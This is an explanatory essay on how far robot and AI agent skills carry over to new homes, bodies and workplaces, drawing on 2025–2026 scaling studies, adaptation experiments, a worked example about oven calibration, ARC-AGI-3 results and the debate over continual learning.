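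An unseen home is a hard test for a robot because the images can change a lot even when nothing important to the task has changed. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) reports that many large robot models are still sensitive to camera angle, lighting and clutter. Many datasets show each scene from only one or two outside viewpoints. Adding varied still images to the training is a partial remedy. It raised average success by about 40% over plain imitation, and nobody has to operate a robot to produce the images.

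### More places or more practice?

In 2019, the RoboNet dataset combined 15 million video frames from seven kinds of robot. In 2023, Open X-Embodiment brought together more than a million recorded runs from 22 kinds of robot, using datasets that many laboratories had converted to a common format. Karcini and colleagues write that this made training across robot bodies a practical research direction. Octo, an open model trained on 800,000 of the runs, could adapt to robots with different sensors and controls. But there was little evidence at first that a robot could perform a task that only a different robot had practised.

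Researchers later studied what kind of data to collect. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which found that performance follows a power law in the number of different environments and objects. Adding new environments and objects helped more than adding demonstrations.

In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with 1,600 demonstrations of arranging a computer mouse, an average of 25 for each of 64 pairings of an environment with an object. Performance in unfamiliar conditions closely followed a power law in the number of pairings, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect fit.

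Shi and colleagues tested variety more directly. They drew three training sets from over a million runs by one kind of robot, each set a tenth of the full size. They trained a model on each set, trained it further on four jobs, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich, and scored it from 0 to 1. The model trained on few kinds of scene scored 0.33, and the one trained on only the most relevant tasks scored 0.36. The model trained on a sample from every task scored 0.46, although fewer of the runs in its set used the skills that the test required. Each model had only 120 trials, so the gap between 0.33 and 0.36 means little, but the advantage of the varied set is larger.

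The Chinese company Xiaomi measured how much the quantity of training data alone can help. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes training on recordings from handheld grippers with cameras, which people can use almost anywhere without a robot. All versions of the model then had the same further training on robot data. Xiaomi tested them on storing shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying sofas, in places and with objects absent from the training data.

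| Hours of handheld recordings | Success in unseen places |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The failure rate fell from 47% with 2,500 hours of data to 25% with 20,000 hours. It scaled roughly as the number of hours raised to the power −0.3, so halving it takes about ten times as much data. If the trend continued, a 10% failure rate would need about 400,000 hours and a 1% rate close to a billion. This forecast is weak because it rests on three data points, and better methods could reduce failures at any given amount of data. A model twice as large already had a failure rate of 21% with the same 20,000 hours.

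A narrower skill needs far less data. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) trained separate small models to pick things up, open doors and drawers, and close them. The demonstrations totaled 23 hours but came from 424 environments, an average of just over three minutes each. In unseen scenes, the models succeeded on the first try in 83% of attempts at picking, 81% at opening and 96% at closing. Allowing up to ten retries raised these figures to between 90% and 98%.

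The models' task was also easier because a person marked the point where the gripper should touch the object. When a general AI model chose the point instead, the results were about the same. The robot's training data may therefore only need to cover how to touch an object, since a general AI model can decide what to touch.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that could control a mobile robot cleaning a kitchen or bedroom in a home that was new to it. Earlier models had mostly worked in places that closely matched their training environments. The company said the model generalized meaningfully but was "far from perfect".

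Cui and colleagues, a separate group, tested a version of π0.5 on picking up unfamiliar objects with a common laboratory arm. It succeeded 25% of the time, compared with about 80% for their own model. The comparison favours a specialist over a model meant for many jobs, but most household work involves picking things up.

A successor, π0.7, followed in April 2026. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model could use new kitchen appliances by recombining skills from other tasks. The model could also make one kind of robot fold laundry, even though all the laundry data came from other robots. The company describes these abilities as first signs, and says π0.7 performs many delicate tasks as well as models specially trained for them.

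Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, ran the broadest home test of late 2026. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports that robots running Figure's Helix 2.5 model tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. In *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success*, Koetsier (2026) writes that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, and that these results came a month into the plan.

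The rise from 9% to 56% is strong evidence that pooled experience can carry over to new homes, even when it comes from people rather than robots. But a 56% success rate is far from dependable. If each attempt were independent, a robot with five daily chores would finish all of them on about one day in 18.

Dyna Robotics, another American company, has gone further with human video, training its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of it. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that performance improves smoothly with every added hour. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, gives the average scores on 14 tasks after some additional robot training: 20% with a thousand hours of video, 28% with ten thousand, 45% with a hundred thousand and 53% with a million.

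At least one skill improved much less smoothly than the average. In a separate test before any robot training, the model never turned a key in a lockbox after training on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time after training on a million hours. A company that tracks only the average could be badly wrong about when a model will learn a particular skill.

Figure, Dyna and Xiaomi all tested their own systems. Cui and colleagues did send their models to a robot manufacturer, a university and a research institute, which got broadly similar results, but people from all three were among the paper's authors. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) took a more independent approach. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and compared pairs of models on the same kind of robot. Using more than 600 trials, *RoboArena* ranked seven general models more accurately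 than conventional central testing did. The ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but even the best of the seven could fail too often to be useful at home.

### Moving a skill to another body

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a single model that controls a pair of small tabletop arms, a pair of larger industrial-style arms and a humanoid. Google DeepMind tested each robot on tasks that only another robot had practised. Models trained on only one of the robots did poorly, while the shared model completed some of these tasks without further training.

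The benefit of shared data depended on how much data each robot already had. The humanoid had the least and gained the most from the other robots' recordings. The tabletop arms already had plenty of data, and the recordings helped them less until the developers also used a training method that aligns the movements of different bodies. That method helped the humanoid less, perhaps because its body differs so much from a pair of arms.

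Even two robots of the same model can differ enough that a skill learned on one often fails on the other. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, trained a model on 50 demonstrations of a robot arm moving a box from the floor to a desk. The model succeeded 98% of the time on the arm that had recorded the demonstrations, but only 18% of the time on another arm of the same make and model.

The problem was that the model had learned commands rather than movements. An arm often moves less than commanded, and the shortfall varies with wear, cable tension and manufacturing differences. If the original arm needs a 12-millimetre command to move 10 millimetres and the new arm needs a 15-millimetre command, the new arm will stop short every time the model sends the 12-millimetre command it learned.

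In the improved version, the model predicts the movement itself, and a simple formula turns it into a command for the particular arm:

command = *W* × movement + *b*

The new arm makes random movements for less than a minute to set *W* and *b*, which then keep adjusting as it works. Success on the new arm rose to 84%. In the argument from copying, *s* was less than a minute, but only because researchers had worked out what differed between the arms. A company that copied the original model without knowing this would have seen a nearly perfect skill fail most of the time on an arm that looked identical.

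Adapting to a completely different robot body takes somewhat longer. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model that predicts future video along with the robot's movements. It adapted to a new kind of robot using 30 minutes of recordings of the robot just playing with objects.

A model may not need training data from many kinds of robot to adapt to new ones. Shi and colleagues found that consistent data made up for the lack of variety in robots. Their model, trained on good recordings from just one kind of robot, adapted to others at least as well as models trained on Open X-Embodiment, which included the robots in the test.

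### When more data makes a robot worse

Pooling more data can also make a model worse. Shi and colleagues cite the developers of OpenVLA, an open robot model, who found that it improved when they removed a dataset called DROID from its training data. This was surprising because DROID, with about 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes in 52 buildings, seems to have the variety that other studies recommend.

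One possible explanation is that DROID's recordings come from many arms of the same model, which respond differently to the same command. When Lee and colleagues trained an AI model to predict movements instead of commands, it learned more successfully from DROID, with an average gain of 54%.

Differences between the people operating the robots can have a similar effect. Some work faster than others, so the training data pairs nearly the same image with different movements. Shi and colleagues corrected for speed but kept differences in the routes people chose, which can be useful alternatives. Performance improved by 15%, the gain they would have expected from 2.5 times as much data.

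Poor demonstrations can also be useful. Developers usually discard low-quality runs because imitating them makes a robot worse, but *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from a method that could learn from them. All three results suggest that pooling often fails because of how a model uses the data, not because the experience is useless elsewhere.

A harder limit is that data with the wrong kind of variety does not carry over to new places. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, November 2026) tested this by having the model π0.5 pick up objects in simulated homes, where it initially succeeded about 30% of the time. The researchers pooled all its practice attempts and used them to improve its performance in two ways. One was to retrain the model on its successes. The other left the model unchanged but trained a *critic*,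 a separate network that chose the most promising of 32 proposed movements.

In one series of experiments, the robot practised picking up a box in up to 16 scenes. This raised its success rate with boxes in unseen scenes by 31 percentage points with retraining and 36.5 with the critic. But with unseen objects, both versions did worse than the original model, although the critic version recovered as the number of scenes grew.

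In another series, the robot practised with up to eight objects, each in a single scene. With one or four objects, the critic version still did worse than the original on unseen objects, but with eight it did better. When Korniak and colleagues compared the two series at eight practice tasks each, practising in more scenes gave a lead of 6.6 points in unseen scenes, and practising with more objects gave a lead of 9.4 points on unseen objects.

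They advise varying in training whatever will vary in use, or "diversify along the axis of desired generalization". A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object can change how the robot has to grip. Lifting a box in 16 kitchens gives a robot no practice at lifting a knife. Practising with a spatula does help, because a robot can grasp a knife in a similar way.

Varying objects and scenes together worked best. When the robot practised with 12 objects in 12 scenes each, success rose by as much as 58 points in unseen scenes and 39 points on unseen objects. Those gains came from a third method, which retrained the model to make the movements the critic rated more highly. But the robot got worse at picking up wine bottles, which were unlike most of the objects it had practised with.

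These experiments were all simulated, so the exact figures may not hold for real robots. But they suggest that a fleet's size can be a misleading measure of its experience. A million robots moving boxes in a million warehouses would collect data with great variety in scenes but almost none in objects. Their pooled data could make it easy for a robot to work in a new warehouse but be of little use in a kitchen.

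### New tasks and common sense

New tasks are still harder for robots than new rooms. Xiaomi also tested its model in RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchens. Among tasks it had trained on, the model completed 80% of those with a single step and 57% of those with several. It completed 32% of tasks that combined familiar steps in new ways. That 32% was more than twice the best earlier result, and π0.5 completed 1.2%.

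A video demonstration can help a robot handle unfamiliar objects. *Zero-WAM* (2026) replaced a two-armed robot's written instructions with a video of a person performing the task. In tests that each included at least one unfamiliar object or container, the robot succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 43% for another model given a detailed description. Success fell to 33% when the video showed three objects in an arbitrary order.

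Robots also struggle to work out things that a person would find obvious. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (October 2026), no general robot model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when the object was hidden or covered, and to zero when it was inside a container. Models with quite different designs failed in similar ways, so switching to a competitor's model might not help much.

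General AI agents may be able to supply the missing reasoning. *OpenRUA* (October 2026) used such agents to control robots directly, without training the agents on any robot demonstrations. They succeeded in 99% of attempts on one benchmark and 87% on another. Programs written by human experts averaged 83% on the first. If agents did as well in real homes, developers would need much less pooled robot data. But these benchmarks consist of short, well-defined tasks, such as stacking objects or passing one between two arms, so they don't show whether an agent could tidy a stranger's living room.

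### What customers still have to provide

Companies that sell robot models in 2026 still expect to adapt them for many customers. In October, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers upload their own data, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their robots. Sacra's *Physical Intelligence* notes that the company does not claim that one unchanged model can do every task reliably. Physical Intelligence's team studies each model's failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next.

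The amount of data needed can be small. When Physical Intelligence released an early model in 2025, it said 1 to 20 hours of recordings from a customer's own type of robot had been enough for a variety of tasks. Xiaomi's 2026 model learned four new jobs, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, from an average of nine hours each. It succeeded in 75% of 40 trials, whereas π0.5 succeeded in 40% after training on the same data.

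Nine hours of demonstrations is tiny compared with the 20,000 hours of handheld recordings used in Xiaomi's scaling tests. But if every new site needed nine hours, a million sites would need nine million, or 450 times as much as Xiaomi used. The sites could collect the data at the same time, so the delay might be only a few days, but someone at each site would still have to spend nine hours demonstrating the work.

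A few well-chosen corrections may be enough when the task is already familiar. Fang and colleagues had users in four places point a phone at a block-sorting task. The phone showed the model's planned movements, and the users recorded a better demonstration wherever the plan looked wrong. The table gives the model's scores (1 is perfect) before and after it trained on these corrections.

| Corrections added | Score in one chosen place | Average score in the other places |
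|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 12 from the chosen place | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 48 from the chosen place | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 12 from each of the four places | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Twelve corrections recorded in the chosen place brought most of the improvement there, and took perhaps 15 minutes to record. They also helped in the other places, so many of the lessons were not specific to that place. Adding 36 corrections from elsewhere brought no further improvement in the chosen place, but results in the other places were best once the data included some corrections from each of them.

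Some customers can already buy robots for work in homes, but a person may still have to operate them. In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* that 1X was selling its humanoid NEO for $20,000. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it from elsewhere. Recordings of that person's work could eventually teach the robot to manage the home by itself, but until then each working robot needs a skilled human, a constraint that copying was supposed to remove.

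## How much local experience does a fast learner still need?

A fast learner needs local experience only for the part of a job that it can neither learn at other sites nor look up in advance. That part can range from none of the job to nearly all of it, depending on how much sites differ and how exact the work has to be.

### Counting the trials

Suppose a bakery chain must find the best oven temperature for each new shop. Thermostats and draughts vary, so the best settings are spread around the chain's average with a standard deviation of *τ* degrees. One test bake estimates the best setting with a typical error of *σ* degrees, because dough and weather also vary. The baker wants the final setting to have a typical error of no more than *ε* degrees.

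Statisticians measure knowledge of a quantity by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the square of the typical error. If the variations follow bell curves, precisions from independent sources add up. Knowing the chain's average contributes 1/*τ*², and each test bake adds 1/*σ*². After *n* bakes the total is 1/*τ*² + *n*/*σ*², and the shop needs it to reach 1/*ε*². It therefore needs

*n* = *σ*² × (1/*ε*² − 1/*τ*²)

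test bakes, or none if *τ* is at most *ε*. The table shows the result when *σ* is 10 and *ε* is 2.

| What the new shop knows beforehand | Test bakes needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 |
| The chain's average, with *τ* = 5 | 21 |
| The chain's average, with *τ* = 2.5 | 9 |
| The chain's average, with *τ* = 2 | 0 |

Copying an expert baker, or pooling every shop's records, gives a new shop the average across shops. The new shop no longer has to learn what all shops have in common, but it still has to learn how its own site differs. When *τ* is 5, that is most of the learning, however good the copy is.

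Exacting work benefits proportionally less, because knowing the average always saves the same number of test bakes, *σ*²/*τ*², which is 16 when *τ* is 2.5. If the shop can tolerate an error of 2 degrees, the baker needs 9 test bakes instead of 25. If a delicate cake needs the setting to within 1 degree, the baker still needs 84 instead of 100.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that keeps opening sites. Suppose *τ* is 2.5 and the chain has measured all its earlier ovens exactly. The first shop needs 25 bakes. The second needs 17, because one earlier oven is only a rough guide to the average. The tenth needs 11, and no later shop needs fewer than 9. A decline from site to site, such as Waymo's shorter launches, is therefore to be expected whether or not the local experience needed eventually reaches zero.

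### Reading a site in advance

The chain may be able to get below nine bakes by using a new oven's model, age and service record to predict part of its difference from the average. Only the unpredicted part then counts as *τ*. Suppose *τ* starts at 5. If these records explain half of the variance between ovens, the new shop needs 17 bakes instead of 21. If they explain three-quarters, it needs 9, and at 84% it needs none. Explaining the first half of the variance therefore saves only four of the 21 bakes.

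Much of the dispute about copying therefore depends on how much of what is unusual about a site appears in plans, photographs or records. An AI system that can read every document about a factory overnight has a large advantage. Pooled data also helps, because comparing many sites shows which details matter in a photograph. For example, a photograph of the second warehouse would show which way its packing benches faced, but only a system that had compared other warehouses would have reason to check.

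Some differences do not appear in any description. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025) trained one controller on 100 simulated robots with different bodies. The controller received details such as each limb's mass and starting position, but not how moving one limb would affect another. The researchers added a memory of each limb's recent movements. The controller already received the robot's current physical state, so anything more it learned from this memory had to be about properties missing from the description. Performance on unfamiliar robots improved substantially in all four test environments.

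### How a model learns to adapt

*In-context learning* means adapting to a new task from the context alone, without changing the weights. Developers can produce this ability by *meta-learning*, which is training a model across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly.

In the bakery example, a developer could simulate a million ovens, show a network the results of a few test bakes from each, and reward it for naming the right setting. Because the ovens differ, the network couldn't do well by memorising one answer and would have to use the test bakes to work out which kind of oven it has. Training should push it towards the calculation in the formula, which balances the average oven against the evidence from this one. Its weights would then store the average and the usual spread, while its context would supply the local evidence.

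The training worlds do not have to look like the real one. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, trained a model entirely on made-up mathematical control problems. They then gave it part of a real robot's recording and had it predict the robot's other actions, choosing from 64 possibilities each time. It was right 17% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing and 4% for a model trained on general-purpose synthetic data.

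That is far too inaccurate to run a robot. Most of the benefit also seems to have come from learning only that physical systems change smoothly. But a model trained on real robot data did worse on tasks that were new to both models, though it did much better on the tasks it had trained on.

### Robots that relearn to walk in seconds

The clearest evidence of fast physical adaptation comes from legged robots. In a 2022 project, a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes by updating its neural network's weights as it practised. Other controllers, such as a 2021 system called Rapid Motor Adaptation, kept the weights fixed and adjusted to new conditions using a few hundred milliseconds of recent movement. That was enough to handle moderate changes to one robot, but not a different body or a broken leg.

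In *LocoFormer*, a paper from the robotics company Skild AI, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended both the training and the memory. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels, and varied their joints, weights and motors. The controller was never given a description of the body it was controlling. It could use up to 18 seconds of past experience, including earlier falls, and training rewarded it for how well it walked after some time to experiment.

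They tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on, and scored each robot from 0 to 1 on how far it got towards a goal.

| Controller | Average score | Score on a two-legged robot without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| Given a description of the body, but with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
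| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A few seconds of experience evidently helped more than a detailed description, at least for a controller that had learned to use that experience.

Liu and colleagues then damaged real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to move forwards with large swings of the thigh. A real two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. Training had included none of the damaged bodies. These were demonstrations, without success rates over many attempts, so they show that such recoveries are possible but not how often robots fail to recover.

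The controller took about 500 times as much computation to train as a specialist for one robot. In the terms of the argument from copying, Liu and colleagues increased *T* by that factor to reduce *s* to a few seconds. The extra computation is worthwhile for a company with thousands of different robots, but not for a company with one.

Robots that handle objects still adapt more slowly than walking robots, needing anything from minutes of corrections to hours of demonstrations. One likely reason is that developers can easily simulate 100,000 walking bodies, but nobody has simulated 100,000 kitchens in realistic detail, including how sticky the jars are. Robots also get clear feedback from their joints when they fall, but may not detect that they have folded a shirt badly.

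### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games that measures how efficiently a person or an AI system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and is not told the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it on their first encounter.

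The score depends on the number of actions, since a player who needs fewer has learned more from each. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system scores

(*h*/*a*)²

up to a small bonus for beating the human. Taking 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore earns 1%. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The table combines the launch results with later ones from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

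| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The developer's setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the context fills up. OpenAI found that without these features, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again at every turn. Adding them raised its score on an easier public set of games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored 48% on the same set.

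Memory can matter more than thinking time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard setup at maximum effort.

The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% happened in the standard setup, so better memory cannot explain all the progress. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and tracked events in its own shorthand. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

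These results are strong evidence that AI systems can learn without enormous numbers of examples. But the games are close to ideal conditions for learning. The same actions always produce the same result, so *σ* is nearly zero and one trial can be enough to answer a question. A mistake usually wastes a few moves, and nothing changes while the player thinks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the model impressive but wrote that the key question was how robust its new ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

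Practice on similar games may also have helped. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained heavily, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. It made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones to reduce this advantage. Models learn to adapt by training on many varied worlds, so adaptation that came from heavy practice would still be real, but it might not extend far beyond puzzle games.

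### What fast adaptation needs

The successes have three things in common: quick feedback, mistakes that the learner can afford, and a new site that resembles those in training.

The formula gives the number of trials a learner needs, so the total time depends on how quickly each trial gives feedback. Three equally clever learners that each need 21 trials could take very different amounts of time. A walking robot that adjusts its motors 50 times a second finishes in under half a second. A kitchen robot that needs ten seconds to try a grip takes three and a half minutes. A drug plant whose cells need 140 hours to produce a batch takes about four months if it runs the trials one after another.

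A learner that experiments will sometimes be wrong, so it matters whether its mistakes do serious harm. The robot without ankle motors learned to walk by falling over twice, but a surgeon or a driver cannot learn that way because their mistakes can injure people.

A new oven needs to resemble earlier ones because the model combines local test results with the average it has already learned. Suppose it has learned from ovens with a *τ* of 5, and a new shop has an unusual oven whose best setting is 30 degrees above that average. After 21 test bakes, the model still gives the average a weight of 16%, so its setting will typically be nearly 5 degrees too low. A model that had learned to expect almost no variation might skip the tests and be wrong by 30 degrees.

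Training on a wider range of ovens would reduce this error, but ordinary shops would then need more test bakes. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think the speed of adapting to new tasks measures intelligence better than the number of tasks a system can already do. But they also stress that no learning method is best for every problem, because each gains its advantage from assumptions about the problems it will meet.

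| Site | Feedback | Mistakes | Resemblance to training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug plant | Days for a batch, months or years for effects on patients | Affordable in small tanks, costly at full scale | Hard to establish, because companies share little data |
| City | Seconds for everyday driving, years for the rate of deaths | Often unaffordable | High for streets, lower for freeways and floods |
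| Kitchen | Seconds for most actions | Mostly affordable, apart from fire, knives and hot oil | High for rooms, lower for objects and tasks |

A pharmaceutical factory is the worst fit because the yield of the whole process appears only at the end of a batch, even though sensor readings arrive continuously.

A robotaxi can get plenty of quick feedback in a city without having to make mistakes. For example, it can predict how local drivers will merge and compare its predictions with what they do. For dangerous situations, such as passing a school bus, it cannot safely experiment, so it needs skill from elsewhere, simulation, or a safe default such as stopping and asking for help.

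Of the three settings, a kitchen should eventually require the least local experience. A robot that drops a spoon can detect the mistake at once and try again. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In 2026, the main obstacle to such jobs seems to be that robots have had too little varied practice with objects. Developers can supply that practice for every home at once.

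### Can better reasoning replace trials?

The bakery formula assumes that every trial is equally informative. A learner that chooses its trials well can learn as much from fewer of them, and this is the best reason to expect an advanced AI to adapt quickly to local conditions.

Suppose a transferred drug process gives a low yield and there are 16 possible causes, such as a different filter or a new supplier's nutrients. Engineers who test one cause at a time may need 15 cultures, or nearly three months. A better planner could restore half of the changed items to their original versions at once. If the yield recovers, the cause is in that half, and the planner splits it again. This takes four cultures, or a little over three weeks.

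The method works only if there is a single cause and each culture gives a clear result. It could fail if two changes are harmful only in combination.

ARC-AGI-3 gives some direct evidence that reasoning can replace trials. In the standard setup, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the whole test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model solved the games in fewer actions.

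In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write their theory of each game as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their next moves. Two Claude models reached 99% on the public games this way, without any change to their weights. That figure somewhat overstates how well the models do on a first encounter, because a stronger model replayed every game on which the first had scored below 80, and the higher score counted.

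A program of this kind lets a model discard bad ideas without using a move to test them. An AI system at a real plant could do the same with a good simulation, and might need only a few physical trials to find where the simulation was wrong.

Reasoning helps much less when only a rare event would reveal the missing fact. Suppose a road floods about once every two years because of a badly placed drain. A robotaxi fleet new to the city has about a 4% chance of encountering the flood in its first month, however intelligent its software is, and it can't create a storm to test the road. The system may find the danger in flood maps, old news reports or the slope of the street, but none of these will show a drain that blocked last week.

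Other facts are slow to appear rather than rare. A vaccine from a new factory may lose strength so slowly in the refrigerator that the loss can't be measured for a year. Storing some doses at a higher temperature speeds up the decay and gives an early warning, but someone still has to check that doses kept cold age in the same way.

AI instances that pool their experience learn general lessons, for example that badly placed drains flood or that a certain impurity shortens a vaccine's life, but they can't always tell from it which drain or batch has the problem. Until an operator learns these local facts, it can take precautions, as Waymo did when it kept its fleet off flood-prone roads.

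## Do AI agents carry their skill from one workplace to the next?

AI agents carry their general skill intact from one office to the next, but in late 2026 they still have trouble meeting a particular employer's standards. Every instance can write a spreadsheet formula on its first day, but it doesn't yet know that last year's sales figures leave out one warehouse, or that the finance director never reads past the first page. Offices should suit a fast learner, since mistakes are usually easy to correct and much of the work leaves a written record. Copying is also most widespread in offices, where millions of instances of a few models already work for different firms.

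If the site objection is right, knowledge of this kind makes up much of a job. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports this, because many of the agents' mistakes would have been mistakes in any office.

### The macrophage on the slide

Patel bases his view on his own attempts to use AI models. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools with them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs, and they did not improve with practice. He still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, because a person would learn his preferences. His editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, without a training course designed for each part of their work.

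Patel made this argument more general in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI developers were paying other companies to build practice environments in which models learned to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach a model once to use tools that every office has. But he thought that most jobs also require skills specific to one company, and that AI systems had no efficient way to learn them.

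Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel answered that it would not be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task. Human workers are valuable because they don't need a custom training process for each task.

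Some invented numbers show why he might be right. Suppose the job takes a technician ten minutes a day, or about 40 hours a year. If an engineer needs 100 hours to collect images and build and test a classifier, the laboratory will need two and a half years to recover that time. By then it may have changed its stain. A second laboratory that stains its slides differently cannot simply copy the classifier.

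The example is weaker now that coding agents can write the training program. People's main remaining task is labelling the images. At ten seconds each, 300 images take 50 minutes, which the technician gets back in a working week. A new human colleague would also need to see some examples.

Patel's broader point holds up better. He wrote that a worker does a hundred things a day that call for judgement and local knowledge, and that these change from day to day. Someone has to notice that a task needs local examples, and later that a new stain has made the old examples misleading. The adjustment *s* is therefore only the first part of the learning a site requires. If an agent needs two weeks of local learning on arrival and three weeks in each later year, it will need 14 weeks over five years, 12 of them after the first year.

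### How long does an able newcomer need?

In a passage that Patel quotes, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responds to people who expect companies to take a long time to absorb advanced AI. He argues that however highly skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do it too.

Patel agrees with him and calls the slow adoption of technology "cope", an excuse for abilities the models lack. If models were like people on a server, he argues, companies would take them on faster than they hire staff. An employer cannot easily tell a good applicant from a bad one, and a bad hire is expensive. Another instance of a model that has already performed well carries much less of that risk.

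The argument in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re* (Byrnes, 2025) is about AI systems that do not exist yet. Byrnes defines AGI as something that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, learning new skills and operating unfamiliar robots after very little practice. Because the definition includes learning quickly in a new setting, the argument is not evidence that any particular model can do so. Immigrants who start a business can also choose work that suits what they already know, whereas someone replacing the technician in the macrophage laboratory has to learn that laboratory's slides.

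Even so, Byrnes's comparison is a good reason to doubt that an advanced AI would need decades to learn the peculiarities of workplaces. People often change jobs, and employers usually expect them to be useful within weeks or months.

Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the June essay, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, instead attributes much of the trouble to how people use today's models, calling it a "Skill Issue". It suggests that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style within a session, users could begin every session with a set of good examples. If an agent keeps undoing an improvement to some code, the programmer could add a comment explaining why the improvement is there. Mowshowitz also suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on its own work from time to time, or train a specialist model that passes anything unfamiliar to a supervisor.

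Mowshowitz also thought the work Patel had put into his AI tools was small compared with the work of training a person. Many employees cost more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor first needs college, medical school and a residency. Mowshowitz cited an estimate by the AI model Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little under half of the learning done on the job.

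If that estimate is roughly right, less than half of what people learn on the job is useful only to one employer. Copying saves AI instances from relearning nearly all the rest, so most of what they still have to learn is specific to each workplace.

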